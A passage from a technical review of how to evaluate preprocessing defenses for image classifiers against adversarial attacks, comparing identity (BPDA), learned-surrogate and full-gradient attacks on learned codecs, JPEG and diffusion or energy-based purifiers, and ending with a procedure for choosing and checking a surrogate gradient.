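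| HiFiC | 61.53 | 59.52 | 44.65 | 24.04 | 11.83 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 44.92 | 39.36 | 28.96 | 16.30 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 59.80 | 56.36 | 47.62 | 35.88 |

The identity works best where the codec does little to lower accuracy on clean images. Without compression, ResNet-50 is 80.64% accurate. Hyperprior lowers this by only 2 points, and the identity attack then removes 86% of the remaining accuracy. JPEG lowers it by 10 points, and the attack removes 73% of what remains. The realistic setting of CRDR lowers it by 19 points, and the attack removes only 9% of what remains.

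Attacking Hyperprior with the gradient from the codec's own code left accuracy as high as on clean images. An attack that ignored the codec did far better. When Räber and colleagues replaced the gradient with random noise, accuracy after 400 steps was 79.22%, compared with 78.92% with the gradient. They diagnose gradient masking but don't trace it to a particular step. A likely cause is the rounding between the encoder and the decoder. If so, an attacker could treat only that rounding as the identity and differentiate both networks exactly. Räber and colleagues don't report trying this.

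Against JPEG, ten steps with the smooth surrogate reduced accuracy to less than half of what remained after ten steps with the identity. Reich found a similar advantage for the cubic surrogate when each step was a tenth of the budget. In the first comparison, each step was a quarter of the budget, so pixels could reach their limits more easily, and the identity still did worse. With 400 steps, the smooth surrogate reduced accuracy to 0.26%.

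When CRDR's realism setting is high, its decoder generates plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to replace what compression discarded. With an identity backward pass, the attacker computes gradients as if any fine detail they add will reach the classifier, but the decoder replaces much of it. The codec's gradient reflects which changes survive. In the example images from Räber and colleagues, perturbations made with the codec's gradient follow the edges of objects rather than spreading evenly over the picture.

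### Unequal numbers of steps

The U-Net beat the identity on every codec, but the paper's list of settings gives 100 steps for the U-Net attack and ten for the identity attack. A longer identity attack might have closed part of the gap.

The extra steps also affect the comparison with the codec's gradient. Räber and colleagues noticed that the U-Net sometimes did better at 16/255. They suggest that large perturbations produce unusual images, on which the true gradient is less informative. Their results for high-realism CRDR point to a simpler explanation:

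| Budget | Codec's gradient, 10 steps | U-Net, 100 steps | Codec's gradient, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35.88 | 47.62 | 20.84 |
| 8/255 | 23.92 | 26.64 | 8.86 |
| 16/255 | 13.93 | 7.98 | 2.54 |

With 100 steps each, the codec's gradient did better than the learned surrogate at every budget. The surrogate is therefore a good choice when the available gradient is broken, as with Hyperprior, but this experiment doesn't support choosing it over a working gradient.

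### When fewer derivatives work better

Räber and colleagues argued in earlier work that compressing an image repeatedly makes a stronger defense, but they now attribute most of that effect to gradient masking. Against 50 rounds of JPEG at a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 67.92% when the attack sent its gradient through all 50 rounds, 43.56% when it sent it through five, and 7.10% when it sent it through one.

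The cubic surrogate probably explains this. One round of JPEG moves every coefficient onto a quantization level, apart from small errors from the decoder rounding and clipping pixels. The surrogate's slope is zero at each level, so later rounds pass back almost no gradient, even though they hardly change the image. Clean accuracy is 71.54% after one round and 69.92% after 50, so a single round closely approximates the whole defense.

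Räber and colleagues also attacked CRDR with gradients from the same codec at other realism settings. Against the high-realism defense at 8/255, the attack left 24.32% accuracy when it used the defense's own gradient and 21.18% when it used the gradient from a much lower setting. Turning realism off in the backward pass raised accuracy to 28.82%. The attack was slightly stronger with the much lower setting than with the defense's own, which suggests that the realistic decoder masks its gradient a little.

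### Does realism make a classifier robust?

Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic output provides real robustness and that masking doesn't explain the results. The best evidence is CRDR, because a single network produced both the realistic and the unrealistic images. After 400 steps at 4/255, accuracy was 19.22% with high realism and 7.68% with low realism. High realism started from a higher clean accuracy, but that explains only part of the gap. It kept 31% of its clean accuracy, while low realism kept 17%.

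They also measured how rough the loss surface was around attacked images. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.05 for the undefended classifier, 0.33 with low realism and 0.32 with high realism. Both versions of CRDR make the surface much rougher, but by about the same amount, so roughness can't explain the difference between them.

Their other argument against masking is weaker. The attack succeeds almost completely at a budget of 16/255, and they infer from this that its gradient must work. But a partly misleading gradient can be good enough at a large budget and still miss many adversarial examples at a small one. They acknowledge in their appendix that CRDR has some masking that standard PGD doesn't fully overcome.

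The protection is also modest. The ten-step figure of about 36% fell to 19% with more steps, and a better attack could lower it further. Räber and colleagues then added CRDR to 11 classifiers that were already robust, with accuracies between 58% and 71% at 4/255, and it lowered the robust accuracy of all 11. They suggest that compression discards features these classifiers rely on, or that the classifiers have overfitted to the kind of noise PGD produces.

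On this evidence, realistic codecs are harder to attack than unrealistic ones with the methods tried so far. The evidence doesn't show that realistic codecs are inherently robust, and it doesn't yet cover codecs based on diffusion models, which produce the most realistic images but take too much compute to test at this scale.

### Purification by generative models

The identity was used successfully early on to attack PixelDefend, a defense built on a generative model. PixelDefend's designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% with BPDA. The identity was a reasonable stand-in for PixelDefend on the backward pass because PixelDefend turns its input into a similar image.

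Diffusion purification changes the image more. It first computes a mixture

√a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

and then removes the noise in many small steps with a trained network. The smaller a is, the more of the attacker's perturbation the noise hides, and the more detail the network has to invent. The designer therefore has to balance robustness against accuracy. In an example from *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, the classifier recognizes a dog after moderate noise but labels it a frog after a larger amount.

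Another kind of purifier uses an energy-based model, a network that assigns each image a number U, with low values for realistic images. It repeats the update

x ← x − (η²/2) · ∇U(x) + η · noise

so that the image drifts toward lower energy.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compared the identity with full gradients on three purifiers. They used the same 510 CIFAR-10 images throughout and a budget of 8/255, with 100 attack steps and 20 random draws per step. The two diffusion models removed noise in 100 steps, and the energy-based model took 1,500. The table gives accuracy in percent, with each prediction averaged over 50 purifications:

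| Purifier | Clean images | Identity with EOT | Full gradient with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, continuous time | 93.33 | 86.08 | 41.76 |
| Diffusion, discrete time | 90.79 | 76.47 | 35.48 |
| Energy-based model | 84.51 | 49.80 | 6.08 |

Both attacks used the same number of steps and draws, so this comparison is better evidence for the value of the full gradient than the codec experiment is. The identity would have made the continuous diffusion defense appear twice as robust as it was. The gap was smaller when the discrete-time model was trained on CINIC-10, a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. Accuracy under attack was then 43.33% with the identity and 37.89% with the full gradient. Du and colleagues don't explain why the identity did so much better there.

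### Why attackers avoided the full gradient

An ordinary backward pass stores the intermediate results of every layer for every purification step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. With the energy-based model, a single CIFAR-10 image filled a 16-gigabyte graphics card somewhere beyond 150 of the 1,500 steps. The identity doesn't need these stored results because its backward pass skips the purifier.

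Du and colleagues used gradient checkpointing, which works as follows:

1. Run the purifier forward and save only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at the purified image.
3. Starting with the last purification step, rerun one step from its saved image and noise, pass the gradient back through it and discard the intermediate results.
4. Repeat until the gradient reaches the original input.

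This gives the same gradient as the ordinary method, apart from tiny numerical errors. For 1,500 steps on a CIFAR-10 image, the saved images take about 18 megabytes and the saved noise takes about another 18. The graphics card holds the intermediate results of only one step at a time. Computing time roughly doubles because each step runs twice. A complete experiment took 4.5 days for the energy-based model and nine days for the continuous diffusion model.

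An attacker can approximate the gradient of a continuous purifier by differentiating a version with fewer denoising steps. In a test by Du and colleagues, this took about 4 minutes per image, compared with 18 for the full gradient. It left 50.59% accuracy, compared with 41.76% for the full gradient and 86.08% for the identity. The adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation for the gradient, took 23 minutes per image and left 91.67% accuracy on 100 images. An approximation can therefore take longer than the full gradient and be no better than the identity.

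### An exact gradient that equals the identity

Du and colleagues compare their headline result for energy-based models, 6.08%, with 54.90% from the defense's original evaluation, but the two figures are for different networks. The original network used piecewise-linear leaky ReLU units, and Du and colleagues trained a new version with smooth units for the full-gradient attack. On the original network, they ran only BPDA, which left 53.50%.

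The reason is in the derivative of one purification step:

J = I − (η²/2) · H

Here I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of U. With leaky ReLU units, U consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, so almost everywhere H is zero and J equals I. The exact derivative of the original purifier therefore gives the same result as an identity backward pass, and checkpointing can't improve on that result.

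∇U is constant on each linear piece and jumps at the kinks, so its derivative misses the jumps, as with rounding. An attacker might do better by running the original purifier forward and using the smooth network's derivatives on the backward pass. Until someone tests that, the 6.08% applies only to the smooth version.

### Random purifiers

A learned surrogate can fail on a random purifier. Räber and colleagues trained a U-Net to imitate one, which took about 2,000 GPU hours. On 100 images at 8/255, accuracy was 69% under attack and 68% without it. The purifier can produce visibly different outputs from the same input, but the U-Net returns only one output per input, so it can only learn a compromise between them.

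At the very large budget of 64/255, the U-Net attack reduced accuracy to 12%, while random noise left it at 27%. Räber and colleagues call these results comparable, but the difference suggests that the surrogate had learned something, though too little to be useful at ordinary budgets. When they differentiated through a purifier with only nine denoising steps, 100 attack steps at 8/255 reduced accuracy to about 20%.

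An evaluator can also remove the randomness. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which random purifiers lost most of their robust accuracy once the attacker knew the random numbers in advance. Few real attackers would know them, but these tests show how much of the protection depends on keeping the numbers secret rather than on the purifier itself. Hoang and colleagues propose a purifier that always uses the same noise samples, so attacking it doesn't require EOT.

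### Defenses designed to defeat the identity

Since the identity attack assumes g(x) ≈ x, some designers try to make g(x) very different from x. In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) require a preprocessor to preserve the classifier's predictions, change the image a lot, act randomly and have no derivative. They combined lossy compression with random resizing and padding, or with a distortion that drops and displaces pixels. They report that 10,000 rounds of BPDA with EOT succeeded less than 7% of the time, but they tested only targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones.

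The distance between g(x) and x is a poor measure of how hard g is to attack. For example, if g brightens every pixel by 0.2, its output is far from its input, but its derivative is exactly 1.

Qiu and colleagues also argue that EOT fails if g has no derivative. But an attacker can combine EOT with BPDA. Against their defense, the attacker would differentiate through the randomly drawn displacement or resizing and use a surrogate only for the compression. A low success rate with the identity would be weak evidence that this attack also fails.

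In *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, Xiao and Zheng (2019) preprocess each image by running PGD against a second, simpler network, starting from a random point and with a budget of 0.2. The main classifier learns to label the resulting images. To attack this defense, they replaced the sign function and the projection inside the preprocessor's PGD with smooth surrogates. The attack worked when the preprocessor took one or two steps, but rarely when it took more than four. They attribute this to errors that accumulate as each step adds another approximation.

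Xiao and Zheng also considered reparameterization, another technique from Athalye and colleagues. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), where h produces only images that g leaves unchanged, and then optimizes z through f(h(z)). For this defense, h would have to generate adversarial examples for the second network directly, which they consider extremely hard. As in the 50-round JPEG defense, though, the attacker doesn't have to differentiate every step. A surrogate for the whole preprocessor would keep errors from accumulating, if one could be found.

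The robustness claims for both defenses rest on attacks by their own designers, so they are upper limits. Later results on codecs and purifiers are better evidence about the general strategy of making g(x) differ from x. There, the strategy did make the identity backward pass fail, but other backward passes removed much of the apparent robustness.

### Printing and photography

When an attacker prints a picture and a system photographs it, the printer and camera also act as a preprocessor. Ink, lighting and the lens all change the image, and the attacker usually has no formula for the combined effect. The attacker can still use BPDA, with a photograph or a realistic simulation in the forward pass and the identity in place of the distortion in the backward pass.

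The identity works as a surrogate for photographing an image only if the photograph lines up with the original, pixel by pixel. For an adversarial patch on the side of a vehicle, a point on the patch may appear almost anywhere in the camera's view. Researchers have therefore added differentiable rendering, in which graphics software computes how each pixel in the view depends on each point on an object's surface. The attack backpropagates through the renderer to the patch and uses the identity for the remaining distortions. It still uses part of its perturbation budget on fine patterns that the camera blurs away, as it does with JPEG.

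### Choosing and checking a surrogate

The following procedure starts with the cheapest attack and adds fidelity where tests show a need for it:

1. **Try the identity first.** Run it for at least a few hundred steps, and stop if it breaks the defense.
2. **Divide g into parts.** Differentiate resizing, shifts and neural networks exactly if memory allows, with checkpointing for long purifiers. Use a surrogate only for the hard steps.
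3. **Test any available gradient against noise.** Replace it with a random vector of the same shape. If the attack does equally well, the gradient is useless, however reasonable its size.
4. **Compare surrogates on the real defense.** On a few dozen images, move along each surrogate's gradient by several distances up to ε and measure the loss of f(g(x)). Prefer the surrogate that raises this loss most, even if another matches g more closely in value.
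5. **Shorten repeated processes.** If g repeats an operation many times, try gradients through one, five and ten repetitions.
6. **Give every candidate the same number of steps.** Increase that number until accuracy stops falling, then raise the budget and check that accuracy approaches zero.
7. **Recheck random defenses.** Save the adversarial examples and run each one through many new draws. In a test by Du and colleagues on 60 images, the standard deviation of measured accuracy across three trials was 5.4 points with one draw per image and 1.7 with 50.
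8. **Combine the attacks.** For a deterministic defense, count an image as robust only if every surrogate and a transfer attack have failed on it.
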